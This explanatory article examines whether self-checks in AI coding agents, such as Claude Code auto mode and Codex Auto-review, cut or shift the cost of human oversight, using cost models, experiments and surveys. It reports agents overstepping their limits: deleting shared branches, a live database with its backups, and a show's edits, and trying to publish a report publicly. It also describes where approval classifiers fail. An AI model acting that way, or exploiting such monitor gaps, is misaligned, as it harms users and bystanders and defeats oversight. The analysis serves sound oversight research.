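# Do self-checks in AI agents reduce the cost of human oversight or move it elsewhere?

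## What agent self-checks are and what human oversight costs

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by acting on software or on the world, such as by editing files, running commands, filling in forms or sending messages. Most agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that software engineering accounts for nearly half of its customers' agent actions.

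Human oversight of an agent means people watching, approving, correcting or stopping what it does. This takes time, and the more an agent does in an hour, the more there is to watch. Developers have responded with self-checks, which are automatic tests, built into an agent or shipped with it, that determine whether an action or a result may go ahead without a person. The question is whether self-checks lower the total cost of supervising agents or move it to places where it is harder to see. Reviewers may stop paying attention, rare but severe failures may occur, people may lose skills they no longer use, and some of the cost may fall on bystanders who never chose to use an agent.

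Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can work on a bug while the developer does something else. It runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit the project and run local commands, but cannot reach the internet. It needs permission to do anything outside the sandbox. Until April 2026, each request went to the developer as an approval prompt, unless the developer had turned off all restrictions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement in which a second agent reads the request and approves or denies it. The paper gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 needed permission. The reviewing agent approved 713 of those requests and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped to ask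 the user after the other three.

A developer who is interrupted three times instead of 720 saves time, but whether the company saves money depends on how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes, what harm those mistakes caused, and who had to fix them.

### How the checks work

The simplest self-check is asking the user a question. Suppose a user tells an agent to "clean up old branches", where a branch is a separate line of work in a code repository, and the agent finds several that fit the description. It can show the user the candidates, wait for an answer and continue with the narrower instruction, or it can guess. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* draws on an internal incident log in which an agent given this request guessed. It matched branch names against a pattern and issued the command to delete the matching branches from the shared server.

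*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often coding agents ask questions. The researchers built 69 routine maintenance tasks and wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it stated the action, how clearly it named the target, and how far the damage from a mistake would spread. Five combinations of model and agent software ran every version with approval prompts switched off. The share of runs that ended in a question ranged from 1.7% to 44.5% across the combinations. Agents asked more often when the target was vague, but wider potential damage made almost no difference. When the agents did act, 56% to 68% of runs touched the wrong object or did more than the task required. One model asked in 31.8% of runs under its maker's own software and in 10.5% under another program. Ji and colleagues tentatively attribute this difference to whether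 the software offers a ready-made way to ask. The models tested were well behind the best of late 2026, so the rates have probably changed.

Each question an agent asks also interrupts somebody. *LHAW* (2026), a paper on deliberately incomplete task descriptions, recommends asking only when the information is worth more than the interruption.

An agent can instead work through a case and, if it doubts the result, pass the case to a person, which is called escalation. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) models this for decisions such as loan applications. The agent predicts the decision and estimates the probability that its prediction is right. If the estimate is above a threshold, the prediction takes effect; if it is below, a person decides. The right threshold depends on what an error costs relative to the person's time. By default, models use very different thresholds.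 GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to escalate at an accuracy of about 53%, while Llama 4 Maverick reached that point only at 92%. Escalation seems to be rare among coding agents. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), a cost simulation of mixed teams, uses a rate of 1% to 3%, taken from usage data.

Coding agents also test what they produce. The agent writes a change, runs the project's tests, reads the error messages, edits and repeats until the tests pass. A model can then re-read the whole change as a colleague would. OpenAI runs an automatic reviewer on every internal pull request (a proposed change awaiting acceptance). It chose settings that miss somewhat more defects but raise fewer false alarms, because engineers bypass a tool that is slow or noisy.

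A checker with the same model, context, evidence and objective as the agent can share its blind spots, as Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched*. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents they reviewed, four had a clearly independent checker. An agent's view of its own work can also be far from the facts. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) reports on 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks, in which one model submitted work in every trial but an external test accepted 44% of it.

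Then there is the arrangement in the Codex example, where a separate model approves or blocks each action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a version called auto mode, and Anthropic describes the sequence:

1. Harmless operations such as reading and searching files go ahead at once. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and undo later.
2. Most other actions, including system commands and web requests, go to a classifier, here a language model that has to return a verdict. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. The software strips out the agent's own explanations, which might otherwise talk the classifier into a bad verdict.
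3. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, under instructions to err on the side of blocking.
4. If that quick pass flags the action, the classifier examines it again, this time reasoning step by step.
5. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, bring in a person.

On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff, the quick pass alone blocked 8.5% of harmless ones, and adding the second look cut that to 0.4%. But on a small set of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, the second look raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic considers the combined check a large improvement for people who had switched the prompts off, and arguably a step backwards for anyone who had been reading every prompt carefully.

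A second model that judges the working agent counts as a self-check here because it ships with the agent, runs without a person and makes the decision that an approval prompt used to leave to the user. OpenAI's documentation calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", and the swap is what matters for the cost of supervision. Strictly speaking, the agent is not checking itself, and designers keep the two models separate on purpose. The working agent's training rewards finishing the task, and Trębacz and colleagues argue that this creates pressure to treat a permission boundary as one more obstacle.

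### What goes on the bill

Human oversight takes work before the agent does anything, because someone has to set permissions for the files, commands and accounts it may use. Rules that are too tight produce frequent approval prompts, and people tired of prompts write rules that are too loose. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules to let commands through. About 5% allowed every command outright, and another 43% had rules with much the same effect. Setting permissions took those users very little effort but provided very little oversight.

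Most people think of oversight as routine review, which means reading prompts, plans and finished work. The total review time is the number of cases a person looks at multiplied by the time each one takes. An agent's accuracy is a poor predictor of how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. A plausible reason is that agents differ in how well their uncertainty predicts their errors.

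False alarms are harmless actions that a check stops. They take up reviewers' time and delay good work, and they increase with the number of harmless actions. Jarmak calculates that a 1% false-alarm rate leads to one unnecessary review per hundred harmless actions, or 10,000 per million. If the block goes back to the agent instead of to a person, the agent may only need to retry.

Escalation also requires someone to be available to receive it. Keeping people on standby costs money even on days when nothing happens, and they need the authority to stop the work and enough context to judge it. Waiting for their decision also causes problems. In Jarmak's account, an agent that carries on in the meantime may have built on the disputed action by the time it is refused, but stopping all work lets one doubtful case block unrelated tasks.

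A missed failure is a wrong action that gets through every check and takes effect. Someone then has to repair what can be repaired. A developer can restore an earlier version of a file in minutes, but nobody can unsend an email. Between these extremes, some lost work can be recovered only by doing it again. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, from Tom's Hardware, describes an agent that reportedly had access to the production server and erased months of editing.

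Besides the work of repair, an agent's mistakes can lead to lost business, leaked data and harm to customers. In the PocketOS incident of 2026, which Ji and colleagues recount, an agent was reportedly working on a task in a test environment when it deleted the company's live database and its backups. Car-rental firms that relied on PocketOS bore part of the damage. Such failures can matter even if they are rare. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of its customers' agent actions are irreversible, but that amounts to 8,000 in every million.

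The last item is maintaining reviewers' skills. A reviewer who handles only rare anomalies loses touch with how the system normally behaves, because automation has taken over the routine work that kept that knowledge fresh. Jarmak takes this point from Bainbridge's 1983 work on industrial process control and concedes that it extends to software agents only by analogy, and that nobody has yet measured the effect there. Jarmak still advises organisations to set aside practice time for the people who are supposed to step in.

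### Reducing a cost and displacing it

A self-check reduces the cost of oversight if it lowers the total cost of permissions, routine review, false alarms, standby, repair, losses and skills, no matter who bears each one. If the visible costs fall while others rise or shift to someone else, the self-check has moved the cost. The visible costs are usually prompts and review hours, because product teams can count them.

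Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, give the sum a compact form. With their notation simplified, the expected cost of one case is

C = a·N + (h − a)·E + λ·W

where N is the number of decisions in the case, a the cost of a decision the agent makes alone, and h the higher cost of one that goes to a person. E is the number of decisions that go to a person, W the number of wrong decisions the agent makes alone, and λ the penalty for each of those. Letting the agent handle more lowers E and tends to raise W. A manager who tracks only the first two terms will record a saving every time.

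Pal and Bhattacharya tested this on a multinational company's purchasing records, using a simple simulated agent that either chose the most common next step or escalated. As they loosened the rule so that the agent escalated less often, the average number of human interventions per case fell from 3.02 to 1.90. The share of cases in which every step the agent took alone matched what had happened next also fell, from 55.6% to 45.2%. For every ten cases, the looser rule therefore saves about eleven interventions and adds about one mismatched case, so it saves money only if a mismatched case costs the firm less than about eleven interventions. This estimate is rough, because a mismatch with past practice is not always an error, but it shows how the same change can reduce the cost of oversight at one firm and move it elsewhere at another.

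The formula doesn't specify who bears λ. Shi and DiFranzo argue that verification still takes work when people stop watching each step. Someone has to define the agent's authority before the run, the system has to keep evidence and allow interruption during it, and someone has to validate the result and repair any damage afterwards. Some of that work falls on people who never delegated anything, such as a colleague whose file changed or a passenger whose booking disappeared. The total cost can still fall when part of it moves to other people. If $20,000 of review is no longer needed and $2,000 of new losses occur elsewhere, the total falls by $18,000, although the people who bear the new losses may be worse off.

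### Ten thousand actions

In a hypothetical company, AI agents take 10,000 actions a day. Ten of these actions are harmful, and each one that goes through costs the company $2,000.

With careful review, people examine every action at $2 each and catch 90% of the harmful ones. With habitual approval, they click through at $0.10 each and catch 13.6%. With a self-check, an automatic reviewer flags 89% of the harmful actions and 2% of the 9,990 harmless ones. People then review only the flagged actions, at $2 each, and judge them all correctly. The 13.6% and the 89% come from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, and the other numbers are made up.

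| | Actions people review | Cost of review | Harmful actions missed | Loss from misses | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 10,000 | $20,000 | 1.0 | $2,000 | $22,000 |
| Habitual approval | 10,000 | $1,000 | 8.64 | $17,280 | $18,280 |
| Self-check | about 209 | about $420 | 1.1 | $2,200 | about $2,620 |

The self-check costs far less overall than careful review, although it misses slightly more. This is a weak comparison, though, because careful review costs more than the $20,000 a day the company would lose with no checks at all. Each $2 review prevents an average loss of only $1.80.

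False alarms matter less than one might expect. With the catch rate held at 89%, raising the false-alarm rate from 0.4% to 8.5% raises the total from about $2,300 to about $3,900. *The More the Better?* (2026), a study of AI reviewers on financial memos, gives the general rule that a more sensitive check is worth having when the cost of a miss, divided by the cost of a false alarm, exceeds the added false-alarm rate divided by the added catch rate, times the number of harmless cases per harmful one. In the example, a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm and there are 999 harmless actions for each harmful one, so one extra percentage point of catches justifies almost exactly one extra point of false alarms. If harmful actions were ten times rarer, it would justify only a tenth of a point.

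The result is far more sensitive to what the self-check misses. The calculation so far assumes that every harmful action costs the same. Suppose instead that the 1.1 harmful actions a day that the self-check misses are worse than the rest, and that careful reviewers would still catch 90% of them. The self-check then loses its advantage over careful review once each missed action costs about $21,600, some eleven times the ordinary harm. Its advantage over habitual approval lasts until about $107,000, because people who approve out of habit would also miss most of the severe cases. The case for a self-check therefore depends heavily on whether it replaces careful review or habitual approval.

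The example also assumes that people judge every flagged case correctly. If they approve flagged cases as habitually as they did ordinary prompts, at $0.10 per review and with a 13.6% catch rate, the daily total rises from $2,620 to about $17,600, eliminating nearly all of the gain over habitual approval. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) includes a milder form of this effect in its cost model, in which a reviewer's reliability falls as escalations accumulate, so an oversensitive check makes the reviewer it depends on less reliable. Auto mode avoids some of this by sending most blocked actions back to the agent, which makes the result depend more on the agent's second attempt.

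The table omits the costs of permissions, standby, separate repair work and practice time. At 10,000 actions a day, these would have to exceed $19,000 a day to cancel what the self-check saves over careful review, which is hard to imagine. But several of them do not shrink with the workload. On the same assumptions, a firm whose agents take 100 actions a day would save about $194 a day, and one engineer on call could easily cost more.

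An average of 1.1 missed harmful actions a day is bearable if one or two get through each day, but much less so if a single fault lets through a year's worth in an afternoon. It is also unclear from the example who bears the $2,000. If the company's customers do, its accounts will include the self-check's cost of about $420 a day but not the harm from the actions it misses.

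## The case that self-checks lower the cost

In the example of 10,000 daily actions, the self-check's advantage over habitual approval was much more secure than its advantage over careful review. People who believe self-checks lower the cost of oversight say habitual approval is the fair comparison because it is what users do. Most of what an agent proposes is harmless, users approve nearly all of it, and after a few hundred approvals few still read the requests. A second model that handles the last request of the day the same way it handles the first could therefore save people time and prevent more harm.

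The companies that make coding agents hold this view, and they have an interest in it because an agent that stops less often is a better product. But some outsiders agree. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber calls the approval of each action a formality, and argues that for many users the realistic alternative to a self-check is no checks at all. Willison (2026), an independent software developer who has been sceptical of security measures that rely on AI, accepts that an automatic check is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps.

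### Review as people practise it

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure alone proves little, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, and OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves even more. A comparison within Claude Code is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual requests, so they do object when they have something substantial to judge. However, a developer can reject a plan just because they prefer a different design, and some of the gap must come from how often there is anything to object to.

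Developers also report approving agents' actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 users of coding agents how often they did this for seven types of action. Of these, 64% often did so for at least one type. The share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for reaching the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Among developers aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often did so, compared with 43% of those who reported none. A clear difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. The sample is not representative, because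 the researchers recruited mainly through LinkedIn and a paid panel and discarded almost two thirds of the submissions as incomplete, duplicate, hasty or otherwise unusable.

After 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) advise toolmakers in *Let the Agent Do It?* not to treat a user's repeated approval as a stable preference, since the user may just have been tired.

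Approval prompts are partly at fault. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files, and user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information (a few cases involve both). A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

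Trębacz and colleagues go further and argue that approval prompts harm security because users find ways around them. Some users switch to a mode without a sandbox, and others write the overly loose rules described earlier. OpenAI's staff found a settings file that always allowed Codex to launch another Codex run with the restrictions off. Such workarounds appear to be common. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either run it with the checks off or clicked "don't ask again" on a system command. It also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off, which leaves no human approval for a self-check to replace.

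### How auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview, for developers who would otherwise have skipped the checks. In August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans, and by November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

Its classifier, the language model that judges most system commands and web requests, must determine whether the user authorised an action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help with the task. According to Anthropic's documentation, it treats only the agent's working folder and the repository's existing remote copies as trusted unless the user adds others. It blocks production deployments, mass deletion in cloud storage, irreversible destruction of files that predate the session, and dozens of other kinds of action. A user can lift many of these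 blocks, but only by naming the specific danger. For example, "You can force-push" is too vague to let the agent overwrite a branch's shared history, because it doesn't name the branch. Such a permission normally covers one action.

If the user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks every push until the user withdraws the instruction. This can fail in a very long conversation, where the software may condense the earlier messages and lose the prohibition.

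In one case at Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this, and the user decided what to do next. If repeated blocks bring back manual approval, auto mode resumes once the user approves the action.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's own site, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. It also describes less work writing permissions. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company with 550 employees, used to maintain lists of approved commands by hand, which its platform manager found tedious.

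The classifier may not account for all of the ninefold gain, because auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. This reduces interruptions but means Claude guesses more. Each classifier check also takes a moment and uses a language model. Anthropic stopped charging for these checks on individual and team plans in August, but many business customers pay for separate classifier calls as part of their usage.

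### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment and answered its permission prompts. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands.

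The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 sessions (13.6%), while the classifier blocked it in 937 (89.0%). The testers' rate also fell over the course of a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also published how often the two disagreed, and the other cells follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
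|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The most important result for the cost of oversight is that the testers stopped 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through, about 5%. If a company used the classifier and also kept its people answering the prompts, the combined catch rate would rise only from 89.0% to 89.6%. With so few cases, the testers' true rate on commands that the classifier misses could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%, but even 11% would bring the combined rate only to about 90%.

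In the earlier example, paying people to click through the 9,791 daily actions that the self-check has already let pass costs the company about $980 a day, at $0.10 per action. At the testers' rate, these people prevent about $114 of harm a day. The extra layer would pay for itself only if each harmful action cost at least about $17,000, instead of the assumed $2,000.

The testers stopped about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught and a smaller share of the ones it missed. There would be no such gap if their mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, so some commands were probably hard for both. A likely reason in practice is that both judge a command by its text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which deletes and rebuilds temporary files in one project but deletes the source code and its history in another project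 with different build instructions. Neither an automatic approver that has only the command nor a person who reads only the prompt can tell the two cases apart.

Anthropic ran this study on its own product, which is a good reason to want a replication. The testers were also not working in their own code, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose own database is at stake. But they knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. A modest bias in either direction would not change the result, because the testers would have had to catch about six and a half times as many commands to match the classifier.

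People can do much better than 13.6%, though. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who approved every action by hand blocked 59.6% of the overreach. Their session was short, the prompts were in plain language, and overreach was common, all of which probably made it easier to notice. If Anthropic's testers had stopped 59.6% of what the classifier missed, adding them would have raised the combined catch rate to about 95.5%. The finding that people add almost nothing therefore applies to reviewers in a run of technical prompts and shouldn't be extended to human review in general.

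In another group of Yan's participants, a model handled 8 of the 18 actions and passed the other 10 to the person, including all 7 cases of overreach. Prompts fell by 44%, but the time people spent fell only from 142 to 120 seconds, presumably because the model had taken over the easy decisions. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no better than the people who had reviewed all 18 actions.

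Another limit of the experiment is that the testers' commands were clearly dangerous, whereas an agent's real mistakes often look like reasonable steps. On 52 real cases of overreach that Anthropic had collected earlier, the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" has not asked it to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic drew the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. A person may therefore have stopped some of the actions that the classifier missed, and people may add more with real overreach than the 0.6 points they added in the experiment.

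Anthropic does not report how much harm the 116 missed commands would have done. Willison also draws attention to this remaining 11%. The first estimate of the break-even point for the hypothetical company was about $107,000 per missed action, assuming that habitual reviewers catch 13.6% of what the self-check misses. With the experiment's figure of 5%, the self-check costs less than habitual approval until each missed action costs about $277,000. Losing an afternoon's work would cost far less than that, but losing a production database could cost well over it.

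### Evidence from ordinary use

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in to the use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Harmful actions of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity.

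This comparison is harder to trust than the experiment because nobody randomly assigned the sessions to a mode. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he turns off auto mode and verifies each step by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. If many users do the same, severe harm is possible in a larger share of manual sessions, so the manual group would look worse even if both kinds of review worked equally well. The flagging may also distort the result. If the safety systems flag attempts that the classifier then blocked, the auto mode group will contain many sessions in which no harm occurred, which lowers its percentage.

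Anthropic reports that auto mode users among its team and enterprise customers ship about 25% more pull requests. Developers who adopt a new mode may already have been more productive, or may give agents more of their work, so auto mode may explain only part of the difference.

More output also means more to review. If each pull request takes a colleague as long to read as before, 25% more pull requests require 25% more reading, which Anthropic's comparison leaves out because it stops at the permission stage. In the survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, 69% thought line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents write. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which pull requests written with AI went through faster and received fewer comments and reviews than those written by people alone, which suggests that some of the extra reading is not done.

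In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% of respondents said that agents reduced their workload. But half of all respondents both said this and rated at least five of ten supervision tasks, such as understanding code they had not written, as very or extremely demanding. These answers are compatible because a developer may do less work in total but find a larger share of it tiring.

### Codex Auto-review

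OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026 on the same reasoning, but its design leaves more of the work to the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the product's documentation, advises users who find too many ordinary actions going to review to adjust the sandbox first. The main differences between the two systems are these:

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that skip the reviewing model | Reading, and most edits in the project folder | Everything the sandbox allows |
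| What the reviewing model receives | User's messages, project instructions and most of the agent's commands | Also the agent's visible messages and the results of its commands |
| After repeated blocks | Manual approval returns after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The agent's turn ends after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| Overreach caught | 83% of 52 real cases | 90.3% of synthetic cases |

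The two catch rates come from different test sets, so they do not show which system is better. Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases because OpenAI's real traffic contains too few dangerous actions. They did not compare the reviewer's catch rate with people's, so their results offer less support than Anthropic's for the claim that automatic review is safer than human review.

The reviewer rarely rejects requests that users would approve. In a sample of requests that OpenAI's users had approved, it approved 99.1%. The other 0.9% must be a mix of false alarms and mistakes that those users had let through, in unknown proportions.

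Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval. This saves less human time than the ratio suggests. Participants in Yan's study needed about eight seconds per prompt, and at that pace the 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions would take about an hour and a half. The larger gain is probably that the agent does not have to wait for an answer. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, told Vorwerck about an agent that worked in auto mode from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. With manual approval, it could have stalled on its first request.

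Auto-review is one of several layers of oversight at OpenAI. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes managed settings that control which sites Codex can reach, logs of its actions and approvals, and an AI system that sorts suspicious events for the security team. That team's time is part of the cost of oversight, but a count of approval prompts doesn't include it. The arrangement may still be worthwhile, since one security team can serve a whole company while manual prompts interrupt every developer. The reviewing model also doesn't examine actions inside the sandbox, so the company relies on the sandbox's limits and other monitoring for those.

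### Keeping people for high-stakes changes

Neither company presents its self-check as a full substitute for careful review. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security. Customers also limit their reliance on these checks. Kunsman, at Gusto, weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake could be. Kai Zhou, the Nuro engineer, uses auto mode for all of his own code, but when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request for him, he reads the review before it goes out. Garner Health's platform manager has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

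This division of labour fits the argument based on how people review in practice. Someone who answers a hundred prompts a day may read none of them properly, but might read five properly if a self-check dealt with the rest. The 39% rejection rate for plans gives this idea some support. But auto mode is now the default, so users have to notice when a task becomes high-stakes and switch to manual approval themselves. Switching does not ensure careful review either, since Anthropic's testers were approving by hand when they let 86% of the dangerous commands through. The advice works only if people read the few remaining prompts more carefully than they read the many, which Anthropic's studies did not measure.

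## The case that the cost moves elsewhere

Leaving the high-stakes cases to people works only if they stay good at handling them. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) gave reasons to doubt that they would. Her paper is about industrial process plants and aircraft cockpits, but people who think self-checks move the cost of oversight rather than reduce it still build on its argument.

An engineer who considers a plant's human operators unreliable will automate as much of their work as possible. The operators keep the tasks the engineer could not work out how to automate, which often include taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill than usual, because the plant is behaving abnormally, but the operators have had less practice than before. Someone who used to run the plant well but has since only watched a machine run it may now be no more skilled than a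 beginner.

Operators also lose track of what the plant is doing. Those who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for its current state. An operator who has to react quickly to an alarm doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on operators who had learned the process by running it by hand, and that later operators would never learn it that way. Her remedies include having operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practice on a simulator if that is impractical. Both take paid time. The better the automation works, the less practice operators get in their ordinary work, so the most successful systems may need the largest investment in training. Strauch's *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*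 (2017) finds these problems as relevant as ever and reports that a lack of manual practice contributed to an aviation accident.

Unlike aircraft, most coding agents can stop and wait. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap, and thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they had enough time. Her point about emergencies therefore applies mainly to agents that act on live systems.

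Her point about lost knowledge carries over better. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. One developer wanted to make a tiny change, something like a font size, to code that an agent had written, and spent quite a bit of time just understanding the code.

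### Verification before, during and after a run

Shi and DiFranzo use the term "reduced-supervision paradox" for the shift of verification into work done before, during and after an agent's run. An agent is more useful when it needs less supervision, but reducing supervision also means relying more on the permissions, records, checks and repair procedures around it. If these are weak, users and bystanders have to do the verification themselves, often too late to stop the action. If there is a dispute, someone may also have to find the evidence and decide who is right.

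Of the 63 public documents they reviewed, 46 were research papers and most of the rest technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. For each document, they recorded how clearly it described the parts of such a system:

| | Clearly described | Partly described |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring or traces of the agent's actions | 37 | 23 |
| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 | 40 |
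| Independence of the validator | 4 | 36 |
| Recovery or rollback | 2 | 38 |
| A way to contest an action | 1 | 28 |

The audit covers only what is documented. A company may have a good rollback procedure that it has never published, and researchers writing about how well an agent performs have little reason to discuss appeals. The criteria were also strict. For example, retrying a failed task did not alone count as a means of recovery. One person did the coding, and the researchers chose documents that gave enough detail about how agents run, so the counts are not a reliable estimate of what share of agents lack a given control. They do suggest that an outsider will often struggle to find out who would repair an agent's mistake.

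In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) describe this work at a computational biology laboratory they observed testing agents on routine analyses. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. Its answer fell within the test's tolerance, so an automatic check would have passed it. But when the researchers went through the procedure, they found that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to be close to the average.

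Auditing the work afterwards can catch such an error, but only if someone reads the record. Passi and Singh cite a test in which a five-agent system answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, or about half an hour of reading.

Someone monitoring an agent live may be able to stop an error before it spreads, but they have to understand the record while the agent is still adding to it. A good visual cue helps. When an agent analysed how flies walk, the lead researcher plotted the front legs' positions to check that left and right alternated. But the plot could still look normal if the agent had shifted every label by one video frame, which can happen because some programming languages count from zero and others from one. Most of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed never actively followed an agent's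 reasoning as it worked.

Steering means setting limits and giving guidance before the run. An agent with too little guidance fills the gaps with its own assumptions, but a user who gives too much has already done much of the work. In a small experiment at the laboratory, the agent did slightly worse with a sparse prompt, while a detailed prompt made the run more expensive because the agent had to process more text.

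### How overseeing agents can wear people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents wears down people's ability to oversee them. Users have to follow a long, fast-moving record while doing their own work. Many respond by approving out of habit or taking shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests. Since the agent does the underlying work, users also get less practice at weighing evidence and questioning conclusions, which they need to do to notice its mistakes.

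Careless approval could also affect the agents, because developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate models. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which users would then check even less carefully. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop. It depends on developers treating approval as a sign of good work without checking it against anything else.

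Their evidence comes mostly from older research on automation, studies of people using chatbots, and developers' own accounts. One study they cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with the help of a language model, but that task is quite different from supervising an agent. Laboratory experiments on attention are more relevant. Passi also co-wrote the interview study and the Data & Society report, so the agreement between these three works is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

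Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Authorising actions is harder than judging search results, but that does not show how much of the decline would remain after years of experience.

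A self-check that replaces hundreds of prompts with a few should make reviewers less tired of approving things, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend automatic checks for matters that need no judgement. But fewer prompts also give reviewers less practice. To keep reviewers capable, they propose measures such as enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI. All of these take up working hours, and Mitchell and colleagues do not estimate how many.

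### Five places the cost could go

Taken together, these arguments suggest five groups of people who might bear the cost when routine review shrinks. Each would leave different evidence:

| Who may bear the cost | What would show that it had arrived |
|---|---|
| The person who sets permissions | Hours spent on rules, instructions and plans rise as approval prompts fall |
| The person who repairs mistakes | Experienced staff spend more time correcting agents' work, or more accepted changes need a later fix |
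| Standby staff | On-call hours rise, or each escalation takes longer to understand |
| Third parties | People outside the organisation spend more time or money putting agents' actions right |
| The future workforce | New staff do worse than earlier recruits did when they have to work without the agent |

The comparison has to be with the human review that the self-check replaced, which was often habitual approval.

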